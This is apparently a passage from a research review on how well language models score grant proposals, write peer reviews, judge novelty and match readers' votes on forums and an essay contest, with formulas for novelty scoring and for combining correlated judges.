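The 0.33 and the 0.62 come from *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). Sandström and Thelwall had six open-weight models score 142 fellowship applications that the Swedish Medical Research Council received in 1994. Reviewers had rated the research question, the methods and the applicant's competence from 0 to 4, and the models used the same scales. Each model scored each application five times.

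The models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the reviewers' scores. The best result was 0.33, from Gemma 3 27b when given only the title and summary. The models' scores correlated more with one another, at 0.34 on average, than with the reviewers' scores, so the models seem to share a standard of quality that differs from the experts'.

Two panels had scored 26 of the applications, and their scores correlated at 0.62. Sandström and Thelwall put the models' best agreement with the experts at 56% of that. Their abstract gives this percentage for Gemma, whose correlation of 0.33 is actually 53% of 0.62, while their conclusion gives it for the average over several models and both kinds of input. The difference hardly matters, because with only 26 applications the true correlation between panels could plausibly be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.81, which means Gemma's could be anywhere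 from less than half of it to about equal.

Panels may also be too strict a comparison, since individual reviewers probably agree with each other less than panels do. Sandström and Thelwall cite studies of large funding agencies in which two reviewers' scores often correlate at only 0.2 to 0.4. A model that compares poorly with a panel could still be comparable to a single reviewer.

The reviewers also had information that the models didn't, because Sandström and Thelwall removed personal information from the applications before the models scored them. The models had to rate competence from the proposal alone. Some of the extra information was relevant, but some may have misled the reviewers. Wennerås and Wold's 1997 study of the same competition found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. A shared prejudice makes reviewers agree more with each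 other and less with a fairer judge. Agreement between people is therefore a good measure of how closely a model could match their scores, but not a good target for the model.

The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* reports a pilot with a stronger model, GPT-5.2 Pro. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research in economics and policy, and publishes their reports and ratings. On 55 papers with at least two expert evaluations each, the model's ratings correlated with the experts' at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the criterion. The proposal calls these results preliminary and doesn't report how well the experts agreed with each other. That figure matters because the model would be about as good as another expert if two experts' ratings correlated at 0.5, but clearly worse if they correlated at 0.8.

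The experts' evaluations were already public, so the model's training data may have included some of them. Reinstein and colleagues plan to rule this out by having models rate papers before the human evaluations appear. They also plan to have the models predict which tier of journal will publish each paper, which would test the models against a later outcome as well as against the experts' opinions.

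### Model-written reviews against paid experts

The strongest result in favour of models concerns written reviews rather than scores. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) used 124 manuscripts, and 134 expert reviews of them, from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help academics improve papers before submitting them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality, so the models were compared with unusually good reviewers.

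Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, first with the experts' instructions and no tools, then with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company because a model might favour text from its own family. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge chose it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

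In King and Worthington's comparisons, the AI reviews ranked higher than the human ones in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in each of seven areas such as methods and sources. The judge first made its overall choice from the two reviews alone, so it couldn't check whether their criticisms were right. When it also had the manuscript, it still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. A separate check of the reviews' claims found about a third as many errors in the AI reviews as in the human ones.

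A model from another company may still favor AI prose. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead after King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in an AI style. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that any of the reviews came from AI, and chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. The sample is small, but the editors' choices make it hard to attribute the whole result to one model's preference for another's writing.

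Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays several objections. One is that a language model produced the criteria for the comparison and nobody checked them against criteria from people. But King and Worthington say the model only decided which topics applied to each paper, for instance leaving out figures when a paper had none, and the objection doesn't apply to the editors' choices anyway. Erz also reports that almost all the papers were quantitative and that the editors may not have known the papers' subjects well. These objections are more serious, because an editor from outside the field could mistake a fluent, generic criticism for an important one. Erz nonetheless agrees that models are excellent at reviewing papers.

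Other comparisons are less one-sided. Dolan describes a study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by three AI models higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria.

### Why a better review isn't a better score

A score is good if it helps put texts in the right order, and a model whose reviews help authors can still score badly. Suppose a model reviews two posts and finds every weakness in both, then gives each a 7. Both authors have an excellent review, but the forum can't use the scores to decide which post to put first.

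King and Worthington's experiment couldn't test scores because RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard, so there were no verdicts to compare. The experiment also didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Turner is impressed by the result but still wants an accountable person to decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish, because that decision depends on what a field should read.

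Reviews and ratings can diverge widely, as one of The Unjournal's papers shows. Experts placed a study of forest regrowth at the 50th percentile, and GPT-5 Pro placed it at the 87th. Yet GPT-5 Pro judged that its own review covered 88% of the experts' criticisms. It may have noticed the same problems but given them less weight. The Unjournal also suspects that GPT-5 Pro overstated the overlap. It seems to have missed the very important criticism that the study trained its statistical model on information from the same period as the regrowth it was meant to predict.

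A forum that wants to use a model's reviews to rank posts would therefore need to test how well the model turns its criticisms into a score. It could have experts score a post using the model's list of criticisms, then compare their scores with the model's. If the scores differ, the model is finding the problems but misjudging how much they matter.

### AI reviews at a large conference

AAAI-26, a major AI conference, tried model-written reviews on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The system took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. Its reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so this trial also didn't test whether a model can rank papers.

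Biswas and colleagues instead measured what people thought of the reviews. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated their agreement with statements about a review on a scale from −2 to +2. On average, they preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantages in finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that people hadn't considered (0.61). They rated the AI reviews worse on the other three, which were dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors in the review itself and giving unhelpful suggestions.

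People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps partly because the human reviews came with ratings that could get a paper rejected and the AI reviews didn't. Among committee members, 49% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

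The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews misjudged papers' novelty, significance and likely impact. In a test with planted flaws, the system caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance, even though it had a separate stage for significance, with web search. That stage alone caught 53%, so some of the problems it found never reached the final review. A forum would do better to get its significance score from a prompt about significance than from a general review.

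## Scoring novelty

A program scores a post's novelty by comparing it with what people had already written, whereas it scores truth by comparing the post with evidence about the world. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, start from the principle that a paper is novel only in relation to some body of earlier work. A post can therefore have several correct novelty scores, one for each body of work it is compared with.

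### New to the world, a field or a reader

Suppose a post takes a method that insurers use to price rare disasters and applies it to spending on pandemic prevention. The method is new to pandemic planning if nobody there has used it, even though it isn't new to the world. A reader who used to work in insurance will recognize it, but most readers won't.

A program could measure a post's novelty by comparing it with everything ever published, with the field's literature, or with what the reader already knows. A forum has its own archive, so it can check whether a post is new to the forum much more thoroughly than whether it is new to the world. The forum may also have a record of what each logged-in reader has opened, but that is a rougher guide to what the reader knows, because people learn most things elsewhere.

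The rubric also has to set how different an idea must be from earlier work to count as novel. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) counts an idea as novel if it differs in purpose, mechanism or evaluation from every paper the search found, combines these in a unique way, or applies them in a new domain. Repeating a familiar analysis for one more country might pass by that standard. The rubric in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) is stricter, because the rater has to judge whether the difference from the closest earlier work would change the scientific claim, the mechanism, what people can do or what they know.

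### Finding the closest earlier work

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, describe a method that goes claim by claim. A model lists what the text contributes, usually two or three claims, and labels each as a problem, result, method or resource. The program looks for similar claims of the same kind in earlier papers. A model then rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely), and the program converts the rating to a number from 0 to 1:

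e = (rating − 1) / 4

With the matches sorted from best to worst, a claim's coverage is

a = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

and the novelty of the whole text is

N = 1 − Σ(w × a) / Σw

where w is 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a method and 0.1 for a resource. These weights reflect a view of what matters in AI research, so a forum would need its own.

Finally, a stronger model reads the list of matches and passes or fails the text. If it fails the text, it names the earlier paper. This step matters because good work usually builds on known claims. Liu and colleagues tried the method on 400 machine-generated ideas that researchers later published at least in part. The stronger model wrongly rejected 1.5% of them, while a rule that failed any idea if earlier work covered even one of its central claims rejected 56.8%.

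### A known result in new words

Suppose a post argues that school trials are subject to an "echo tax". Pupils at the same school resemble one another, so 1,000 pupils from 40 schools provide less information than 1,000 unrelated pupils. The post doesn't mention that statisticians call this the design effect, or that Leslie Kish explained it in a 1965 textbook.

Without a search, a judge model can use only the post and what it learned in training. A strong model may well recognize the design effect. If it doesn't, it might score the post 7 out of 10, because the argument is clear, the term seems new and the model can't identify a predecessor.

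A search helps only if its query uses the right words. The table below compares two searches, one using the author's term and the other describing the idea without it. The program keeps the three best matches for each claim.

| Claim in the post | Weight | Ratings, searching for "echo tax" | Coverage | Ratings, searching for the idea | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that treat schoolmates as unrelated look too precise (problem) | 0.4 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.21 | 5, 4, 3 | 0.86 |
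| The distortion grows with the number of pupils per school (result) | 0.3 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.21 | 5, 5, 3 | 0.93 |
| Reduce the sample size by the "tax" before calculating the margin of error (method) | 0.2 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.14 | 5, 3, 3 | 0.79 |
| Novelty of the post | | | 0.80 | | 0.13 |

Searching for "echo tax" makes the post look newer than the model guessed. The other search gives it a score of about 1 out of 10 and supplies a source that readers can check. That low score measures novelty to the world. If nobody on the forum has explained the design effect, the post is still new there, and a comparison with the archive would score it highly.

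A program seems to have little trouble recognizing a reworded idea when the source is among the papers it checks. Liu and colleagues had a model rewrite 95 recent AI papers as new proposals in four ways, the most extreme of which started from a different theory. When the original was among about 20 candidate papers, their method rejected 367 of the 380 rewrites and named the right source for 366. When they removed the original, it rejected only 18. Another check rejected nearly every rewrite whether or not the original was included (380 with it, 359 without).

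With so few candidates, this barely tested the method's ability to search. The method also did much worse at finding the earlier work that human reviewers had named. In 160 papers where a reviewer named a specific predecessor, it ranked that predecessor first only 21% of the time.

### Measuring distance instead

A cheaper method uses text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and a simple novelty score is

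novelty = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier text)

Liu and Zhai tested a score of this kind on 100 papers from each of ten AI research topics. Adding an exact copy of a paper to the earlier work lowered the paper's novelty score every time, and adding a paraphrase lowered it 99% of the time. But when they reworded a quarter of a paper's claims and scattered them among other papers, the score fell only 66% of the time, not far above chance.

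Distance is also an imperfect measure of novelty. The school-meals post shares most of its vocabulary with every news story about the trial, so its embedding will be close to theirs, even though nobody else has pointed out the error. A rambling post that mixes unrelated subjects may be far from everything. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) found in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* that research questions from published papers were closer to the background literature than questions written by models, yet experts judged the published ones less obvious.

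Embeddings are better suited to finding candidates for a model to compare. In the 160 papers for which a reviewer named a predecessor, the nearest paper by embedding was that predecessor 37% of the time, which beat the claim-by-claim ranking. For the final score, comparing contributions seems to work better than embedding distance. *NoveltyScope* (2026) compares contributions to score novelty on a five-level scale. Its best result was an average error of 1.16 levels, compared with 1.68 for an embedding baseline.

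### How novelty checks fail

A search can miss relevant prior work. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) combined keyword searches with the papers that each submission cited. Without the citations, only 32% of the ten most relevant papers stayed the same. Many forum posts cite little or nothing, so a program would often have to rely on keyword searches alone. An empty search result should therefore make the novelty score less certain instead of raising it to the maximum.

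A model that scores novelty without searching can't take into account anything published after its training. Searching solves this, but the program then has to ignore everything published after the post it is scoring. Otherwise, an influential post will look unoriginal because so many people have repeated its ideas.

Search results can also mislead a model that would have been right without them. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, but dismissed it as a mere combination when given one paper on each concept. In another case, a model correctly described an idea as a broad mix of known components, then judged it novel because the few papers it received didn't contain the same mix.

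Correct new claims are hard to tell from errors. A correct claim that contradicts the literature has no earlier support, and neither does a claim that nobody has made because it is plainly wrong, so both should score high on novelty. If a forum averaged truth and novelty into one number, a new mistake could score as well as a sound but familiar post. It would be better to show the scores separately and have a specialist review posts that seem new but that the truth checker couldn't settle.

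Models may also prefer ideas that only sound daring. *HindSight* (2026) found that models' novelty scores correlated negatively with whether matching research later appeared. Models gave high scores to ambitious, broadly worded ideas. Ideas grounded in the literature looked incremental but more often anticipated real papers. Judging ideas by later research is also biased, because an idea too original for anyone else to pursue would count as a failure.

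### Tests against experts

*Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared reviews by eight models with expert reviews of nearly 700 papers that ICLR had rejected. The models readily praised novelty but rarely criticized a lack of it, which the experts often did. King and Worthington, whose AI reviews beat those of paid experts, cite the paper when they list "failure to recognize or reward novelty" among the known worries about AI reviewers, but the result was almost the reverse. Because all the papers had been rejected, the comparison also provides little evidence about whether models recognize outstanding originality.

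Models were similarly lenient in most other tests. In *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025), they gave papers the highest novelty score regardless of the experts' scores. Sinhahajari and colleagues asked two experts to compare 50 research questions from published papers with questions by GPT-5.5, without telling them which were which. One expert found the published question less obvious in 78% of pairs, and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82% of pairs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 52%. The experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, but with the models only 22% to 40% of the time.

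Afzal and colleagues got a much better result by telling the model how to judge novelty. They studied how reviewers of 182 ICLR submissions had argued about novelty, then had GPT-4.1 check the authors' claims independently and compare each contribution with earlier work. Its conclusions matched a reviewer's 75.3% of the time, while two human reviewers matched each other 62.8% of the time. With a naive prompt, the model matched a reviewer only 24.7% of the time, and most of the improvement came from the better instructions. The failure that Shin and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to not telling the model how to judge novelty.

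The 75.3% is probably somewhat too high, because Afzal and colleagues designed the prompt on the same 182 papers and used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the conclusions matched. Even so, the system remained lenient, with a more positive view than the reviewer in 16.3% of cases and a more negative one in 3.0%.

Models do worse when they have to give a precise score. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) collected 1,381 ideas from ICLR papers whose reviewers had closely agreed about novelty, and converted the reviewers' ratings to a scale from 1 to 5. It tested seven models on 277 of these ideas. No model gave a 1 to any of the 15 ideas whose converted rating was 1. The best models were off by 0.93 points on average, which is worse than the 0.86 that would result from giving every idea a 3.

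Newer models have hardly changed this. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (*Think-Probe-Respond*, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the same 277 ideas and found average errors of 0.8 to 1.0. Most scores were still 3s and 4s. The models' written reasons were much better than their scores and covered most of the experts' arguments. A model's list of overlaps with earlier work may therefore be more useful to a forum than its score.

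Sternlicht and colleagues made the task easier by choosing ICLR 2026 papers that reviewers agreed were original or agreed were not. Claude Opus 4.6 told them apart fairly well, scoring 80.5 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. But small changes in wording could alter the verdicts. One prompt asked which of two ideas was novel and mentioned that conference reviewers had found only one of them novel. When the researchers left out the mention of reviewers, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs with one human and one machine-generated idea, and its accuracy fell below 50%.

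Searching the literature helped some models in this test and made no clear difference to others. Two tools built to check novelty did worse than the cheapest simple prompt and cost up to 32 times as much. The task differs from the one in the echo-tax example, which seems to conflict with these results. Sternlicht and colleagues asked whether an idea was original enough for a top conference, which is partly a matter of taste. A search should help most when there is one specific earlier idea to find.

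Expert novelty ratings are also a doubtful standard to test against. Liu and Zhai took ICLR papers whose reviewers agreed that novelty was very high or very low, and found that these ratings matched the decision to accept or reject at least 93.5% of the time. One novelty checker's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ratings for technical novelty. The correlation was still 0.68 when Liu and Zhai gave the checker search results for a random other paper, and it disappeared among accepted papers alone, so the checker had apparently been rating general quality.

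A much larger set of ratings now comes from RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge*, for which experts scored the novelty of close to 38,000 publications. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*, reports that 30 teams built tools to predict such scores. More ratings will reduce noise, but they won't correct the bias if experts everywhere confuse novelty with quality.

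A forum can avoid that problem by testing its checker without ratings, as Liu and Zhai did. It could add a reworded, earlier-dated copy of a post to a test version of its archive, then score the post again. If the score doesn't fall, or the copy isn't identified in the verdict, the checker isn't measuring novelty.

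## Tests of model scores against readers' votes

Expert ratings are scarce and expensive, but a forum already has votes on everything it has published. Two small projects compared models' scores with readers' votes, one on the EA Forum and the other in a blog's essay contest. In both, the models tended to give higher scores to texts that readers liked. Whether this agreement shows that the scores are good depends on what readers were voting for.

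### Grading posts on the EA Forum

Matt Brooks and Alejandro Botas collected the EA Forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025 during the Future of Life Foundation's Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning, a twelve-week programme in 2025. Botas then had models grade every fourth post by date. For each post, a model first picked out relevant background from related earlier posts. The grading model then read the post, the background and a rubric, and gave a score from 1 to 10.

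| Criterion | What the model scored |
|---|---|
| Value | How much the information would matter if it were accurate |
| Cooperativeness | Whether the post is easy to follow and explains what readers need |
| Reasoning quality | How sound and complete the arguments for the main claims are |
| Empirical evidence quality | How well the evidence supports the main claims |
| Precision | Whether the level of detail suits the reader |
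| Overall epistemic quality | All of the above, combined as the model saw fit |

"Value" is close to significance, but no criterion covers novelty. Botas left out accuracy because it was hard to turn into something a model could score. If the school-meals post were wrong about the statistical error, it could still be clear, well argued and important if true. The false claim would lower the post's grade only if the model noticed a flaw in the argument or the evidence.

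The models also scored some things that aren't virtues, such as the author's fame, how provocative the post was and how clickable its title was. They predicted each post's karma too, partly from the karma of related earlier posts.

Botas thinks the best test of the grades would be to have philosophers grade the same posts with the same rubrics. As an easier first step, he compared the grades with karma. With a one-line prompt to rate a post's "holistic epistemic quality", stronger models in the GPT-5 series gave scores that correlated more closely with karma than weaker models' scores did. More careful prompting and added context also raised the correlation with the same model.

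Botas argues that a better judge of quality should agree more with karma, up to a limit set by noise and the voters' own judgement. He doesn't think the models have reached that limit, so he takes a higher correlation with karma as a probable sign of a better grader.

Botas also considers other explanations for the correlations. The models probably hadn't memorized the karma scores, because the correlations were about the same for posts written before and after their training data ended. But a post's text can reveal who wrote it, and a well-known name may attract votes whatever the post's quality. The fame scores correlated a little more with the quality scores than with scores for things like clickability, which Botas thinks may be reassuring. This could mean that well-known authors write better posts, or that models grade them generously. Removing clues to the author's identity from some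 posts and grading them again would help distinguish these two explanations.

### The job listing that scored well

One commenter suspected that the grades reflected tone or complexity of language, which would also correlate with karma. The commenter suggested asking the model how "well structured" or "articulate" each post was. If those scores matched karma just as closely, the grades' correlation with karma would be poor evidence that the model was judging the reasoning.

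Another commenter noticed that a news update with job listings had received a particularly high grade for epistemic quality. This single example suggests a gap in the rubric. A job listing makes few claims and hardly argues for any of them, so it contains little that a model could mark down. A forum could let the model answer "not applicable" for such posts and then exclude them from any ranking by quality of reasoning.

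Botas agreed with the first commenter that the grades partly measure things that models mistake for quality, and said they were probably worse than karma. He still considers crude grades useful where nobody has voted, such as on drafts or outside the Forum. He also pointed out that the prompt matters, because quality scores correlated more with karma and controversy scores more with the number of comments. The models were therefore not just giving the same general score for each prompt. But polished prose could raise a quality score without raising a controversy score, so this difference doesn't answer the objection about style.

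The work also led to a template for Winnow, a tool that gives writers comments on a draft from people and AI reviewers. Rob Gordon, who presented it, says its five AI reviewers are based on qualities that correlated with karma, such as precision and use of evidence. This seems a safer use of the grades than ranking, since a writer can ignore a bad comment.

Botas also used the grades to look for good posts that readers had overlooked. A list of such posts would be the most useful result for a forum, but a correlation with karma doesn't measure the list's accuracy. The listed posts have high grades and low karma, so somebody has to read them to find out whether they are good.

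### An essay contest

The blog Astral Codex Ten has a cleaner set of votes. Its 2025 contest, for reviews of anything except books, had 141 entries, according to *Non-Book Review Contest*. Readers chose which entries to read and rated them without being told who wrote them.

The contest ranked entries by average rating instead of adding up votes. An essay about orgies received an unusually large number of ratings, but its average was not unusual, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Non-Book Review Contest 2025 Winners* (2025). Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, gave it an honourable mention for the number of ratings alone.

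In *I’ve Solved Content Discovery!*, Philosophy bear tested whether language models could reproduce the readers' ranking on a sample of 57 essays of up to 8,000 words. Alexander had published exact average ratings for only some of them.

| Group | Essays | Rank within the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Finalists | 5 | Somewhere from 1 to 5 |
| Honourable mentions | 2 | 6 or 7 |
| Other essays with published ratings | 30 | Exact, from 8 to 37 |
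| Random choice from the remaining entries | 20 | Somewhere from 38 to 57 |

Each essay was paired with ten different essays and shown first in five of the pairs. For each pair, a model read both essays and scored each from 0 to 10, without giving reasons. The prompt defined 5 as a typical contest entry and told the model to use the whole scale. An essay's final score was its average over the ten pairs.

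This method combines pairwise comparison with pointwise scoring. The model compares the essay with a rival and scores both, so the scores show how far apart the two essays are. Philosophy bear had first asked only which essay was better, but this lost too much information, and the models favoured whichever essay came first.

Two Claude models, the small Haiku and the larger Opus, judged the same pairs, and Philosophy bear averaged their rankings. The averaged ranking had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Four of the five finalists were in the models' top five. A random ordering of the essays would have had about a 1 in 16,000 chance of doing at least that well.

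The models ranked the fifth finalist, an essay about taking part in early drug trials, only 19th. Philosophy bear suspects the essay appealed especially to this audience because Alexander is a doctor and many of his readers have medical backgrounds.

Scoring an essay with both models cost about 50 cents, or 5 to 10 cents with Haiku alone. Philosophy bear suggests that LessWrong try something similar. The essay mentions about ten submissions a day, which would cost about $5 a day to score with both models.

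### Limits of the contest result

The sample included none of the contest's three winners, because one had been withdrawn by its author and the other two were longer than 8,000 words. Alexander's readers had chosen the winners in a separate ranked-choice vote, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Vote In The 2025 Non-Book Review Contest* (2025), so the experiment tested only agreement with the first-round ratings.

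Leaving out long essays may matter. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that only very long reviews had received median scores above 8. Readers would also most like to know in advance whether a piece is worth their time when it is long.

For 27 of the 57 essays, Philosophy bear knew only a range of possible ranks. The correlation of 0.76 is therefore the estimate that best fits the exact ranks and the ranges together. How the models ordered the bottom 20 essays among themselves did not affect it. Even with exact ranks for every essay, a correlation of 0.76 in a sample of 57 would be consistent with a true correlation from about 0.62 to 0.85.

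Just before publishing the first results, Philosophy bear asked Opus to justify a low score and discovered that the "essay" was four essays stuck together. A script had split the contest documents in the wrong places. This spoiled 14 texts, including all the outliers, though five of the 14 were only cut short. Without these texts, the correlation was much higher. Philosophy bear reran the matches with corrected texts, added two eligible essays, and dropped two more faulty ones that were found too late.

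These errors probably lowered the first correlation, because a model can't match readers' opinions of an essay if it gets the wrong text. But some choices of method could have inflated the final correlation. For example, Philosophy bear decided to average the two models' scores only after seeing that each model did well. Choosing the method in advance would make the next test more convincing.

Philosophy bear also looked for signs that the models were rewarding surface features. Sentence length, readability and variety of vocabulary had almost no relation to the models' scores or the readers'. This is mild evidence against the worry about style raised on the EA Forum. But these measures can't detect a confident tone, and the sample is too small to rule out modest effects.

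The models might also have seen the contest's results in training, since Alexander had published them months earlier. Philosophy bear thinks this is unlikely, partly because automated tools couldn't access the essays. Using a contest with unknown results would rule this out, and Philosophy bear planned to repeat the test on the 2026 book review contest. Astral Codex Ten's *Choose Book Review Finalists 2026* (2026) asked readers to rate the contest's 162 entries from 1 to 10 and showed them in random order by default. In August, the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) was still releasing the finalists, with the final vote to follow. Searches found no results from a repeat of the test.

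### Correcting for noisy readers

Philosophy bear corrected the 0.76 for noise in the readers' averages and got 0.80, assuming 32 raters per essay and a reliability of 0.5 for a single rater. Those assumptions give a smaller correction. By the formula for averaging repeated runs, the average of 32 such raters has a reliability of

32 × 0.5 / (1 + 31 × 0.5) = 0.97

and the corrected correlation is 0.76 / √0.97, or 0.77.

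An estimate of 0.80 requires a single rater's reliability to be about 0.22. This is plausible, since agreement between two reviewers of a grant proposal is often only 0.2 to 0.4, and Philosophy bear suspected that 0.5 was too high. But the essays may have had more than 32 raters each. A reader of Astral Codex Ten worked out likely vote counts from the decimals in Alexander's spreadsheet. For example, an average of 6.65789473684211 is 253/38, so that essay probably had 38 votes. Other essays seemed to have 45, 75 or as many as 101. More raters mean less noise and a smaller correction, so the best estimate is probably between 0.77 and 0.80.

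Noise matters much more when the reference judgement comes from one person. If a single rater's reliability is 0.22, a model that correlates 0.80 with the readers' shared taste will correlate only 0.80 × √0.22 = 0.38 with one reader's ratings. The same model could therefore look mediocre when tested against single reviewers and excellent against the average of dozens.

The reliability of a single reader also determines how many votes the model's score is worth. If that reliability is 0.22, the score predicts readers' shared taste about as well as the average of six readers' ratings. If it is 0.5, the score is worth fewer than two readers' ratings. Either way, the score would help most with a new post that hardly anyone has read, and add less once dozens of people have rated it.

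### Predicting the vote instead of judging quality

In a follow-up, Philosophy bear told Opus to predict how each essay would do with this audience instead of judging its quality. The predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the readers' ranking, higher than Opus's result with the quality prompt. Philosophy bear estimates that these predictions are worth about eight readers' ratings.

The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.1). The new prompt also asked for about 120 words on each essay's likely reception before the scores, while the quality prompt allowed no explanation. The written assessment may have helped more than the focus on the audience. Running the quality prompt with a written assessment would show how much each change contributed.

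Philosophy bear (2026) warned in *What if self-promotion didn't matter anymore?*, the proposal for the experiment, that a model told to please a certain audience may cater to a caricature of it, for instance by assuming that Alexander's readers will love anything that mentions Bayesian reasoning. Something like this seems to have happened. The predictions correlated at about 0.35 with how stereotypically masculine an essay's content was, as rated by another Claude model, but the readers' ranking showed no such preference, and neither did Opus with the quality prompt. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so it may not hold up. But a model can predict an audience well on average and still attribute to it a prejudice it doesn't have, and some authors would lose places as a result.

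Philosophy bear suspects that the prediction prompt is better at forecasting votes but worse at giving essays the scores they deserve, and doubts that an even higher correlation would be desirable.

The two models' disagreements raise the same problem, because a forum that picked the model closest to its readers would be letting popularity settle a question of taste. Philosophy bear's contest entry, a review of a living friend's soul, was in the random part of the sample. Opus ranked it just inside the top third and Haiku put it near the bottom quarter. Across the sample, Opus tended to rank essays with strange premises higher than Haiku did, and the gap between their rankings correlated at 0.55 with how strange the premise was. Readers leaned towards Opus on strange premises but were closer to Haiku on experiments with form.

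### Popularity as a reference judgement

If votes reflect quality at all, a good judge should agree with them more than a random one would. Agreement with votes is therefore a reasonable first check on a model, and a failure on this check needs an explanation. But votes also reflect things other than quality. *rohinmshah's shortform* gives examples of EA Forum posts with high karma and clearly wrong arguments, and warns readers not to rely on karma alone as a sign of sound reasoning.

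Using votes to choose between models is riskier than using them as a first check. Suppose karma depends only on quality and broad appeal, which are unrelated to each other. It correlates with quality at 0.5, about what Young found with the Decade Review, and with appeal at 0.87. A judge's correlation with karma is then

0.5 × (correlation with quality) + 0.87 × (correlation with appeal)

| Judge | Correlation with quality | Correlation with appeal | Correlation with karma |
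|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge of quality | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Judge A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Judge B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Judge C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.66 |

Choosing the judge whose scores correlate most with karma would pick judge C, which can barely recognize quality, over the perfect judge. The comparison can mislead even among judges whose correlations are below the perfect judge's 0.50, since judge B agrees with karma much more than judge A does but is no better at judging quality. The higher correlations of the stronger GPT-5 models could have come from better judgement of quality, a better sense of what appeals to readers, or both.

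How much this matters depends on what the forum wants the score for. Philosophy bear mainly wants to find good writers whom few people read, such as a blogger with 37 subscribers. A score that predicts what readers would think of an essay is useful for that, even if their taste is imperfect. The contest's average ratings are a better reference than karma for this purpose, because karma also depends on how many people saw the post and who wrote it. Neither reference is good enough for judging whether a post's argument is sound.

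Philosophy bear suggests a way to test whether a model's scores measure something better than popularity. Readers could name 10 to 20 people whose collective judgement they trust more than their own. If the model agreed with that panel more closely than ordinary readers did, readers would have a reason to trust its scores even where they disagreed with them.

A forum could ask the panel to read only 40 posts, 20 with high model scores and low karma and 20 with the reverse, mixed together with the authors and karma hidden. If the panel preferred the first group, the model would be finding good posts that voters had missed. If the panel preferred the second, the forum would do better to trust the votes on posts like these.

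## Combining the scores of several models

The essay test averaged the rankings of two Claude models. A forum could also average nine models from seven companies, in the hope that the others will offset one model's errors. This helps less the more often the models make the same errors.

### The effective number of votes

Suppose a judge's score for a post is typically off by 1 point. If nine judges err independently, some score the post too high and others too low, so much of the error cancels. Their average is typically off by 1/√9, or 0.33 points. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r across posts, the average squared error is instead

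r + (1 − r)/k

where k is the number of judges. Adding judges shrinks only the second term. With r = 0.4, the typical error is 0.68 points for nine judges and 0.64 for a hundred, and it never falls below 0.63. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the first term as a constant price that a group pays for correlation.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate:

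effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine judges with r = 0.391 are worth 9/4.128 = 2.18 votes, while nine voters with r = 0.1 are worth 9/1.8 = 5. As a panel grows, its worth approaches 1/r, so even a thousand judges with r = 0.391 would be worth less than 2.6 votes. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives this limit for equally correlated experts.

### What panels of models are worth

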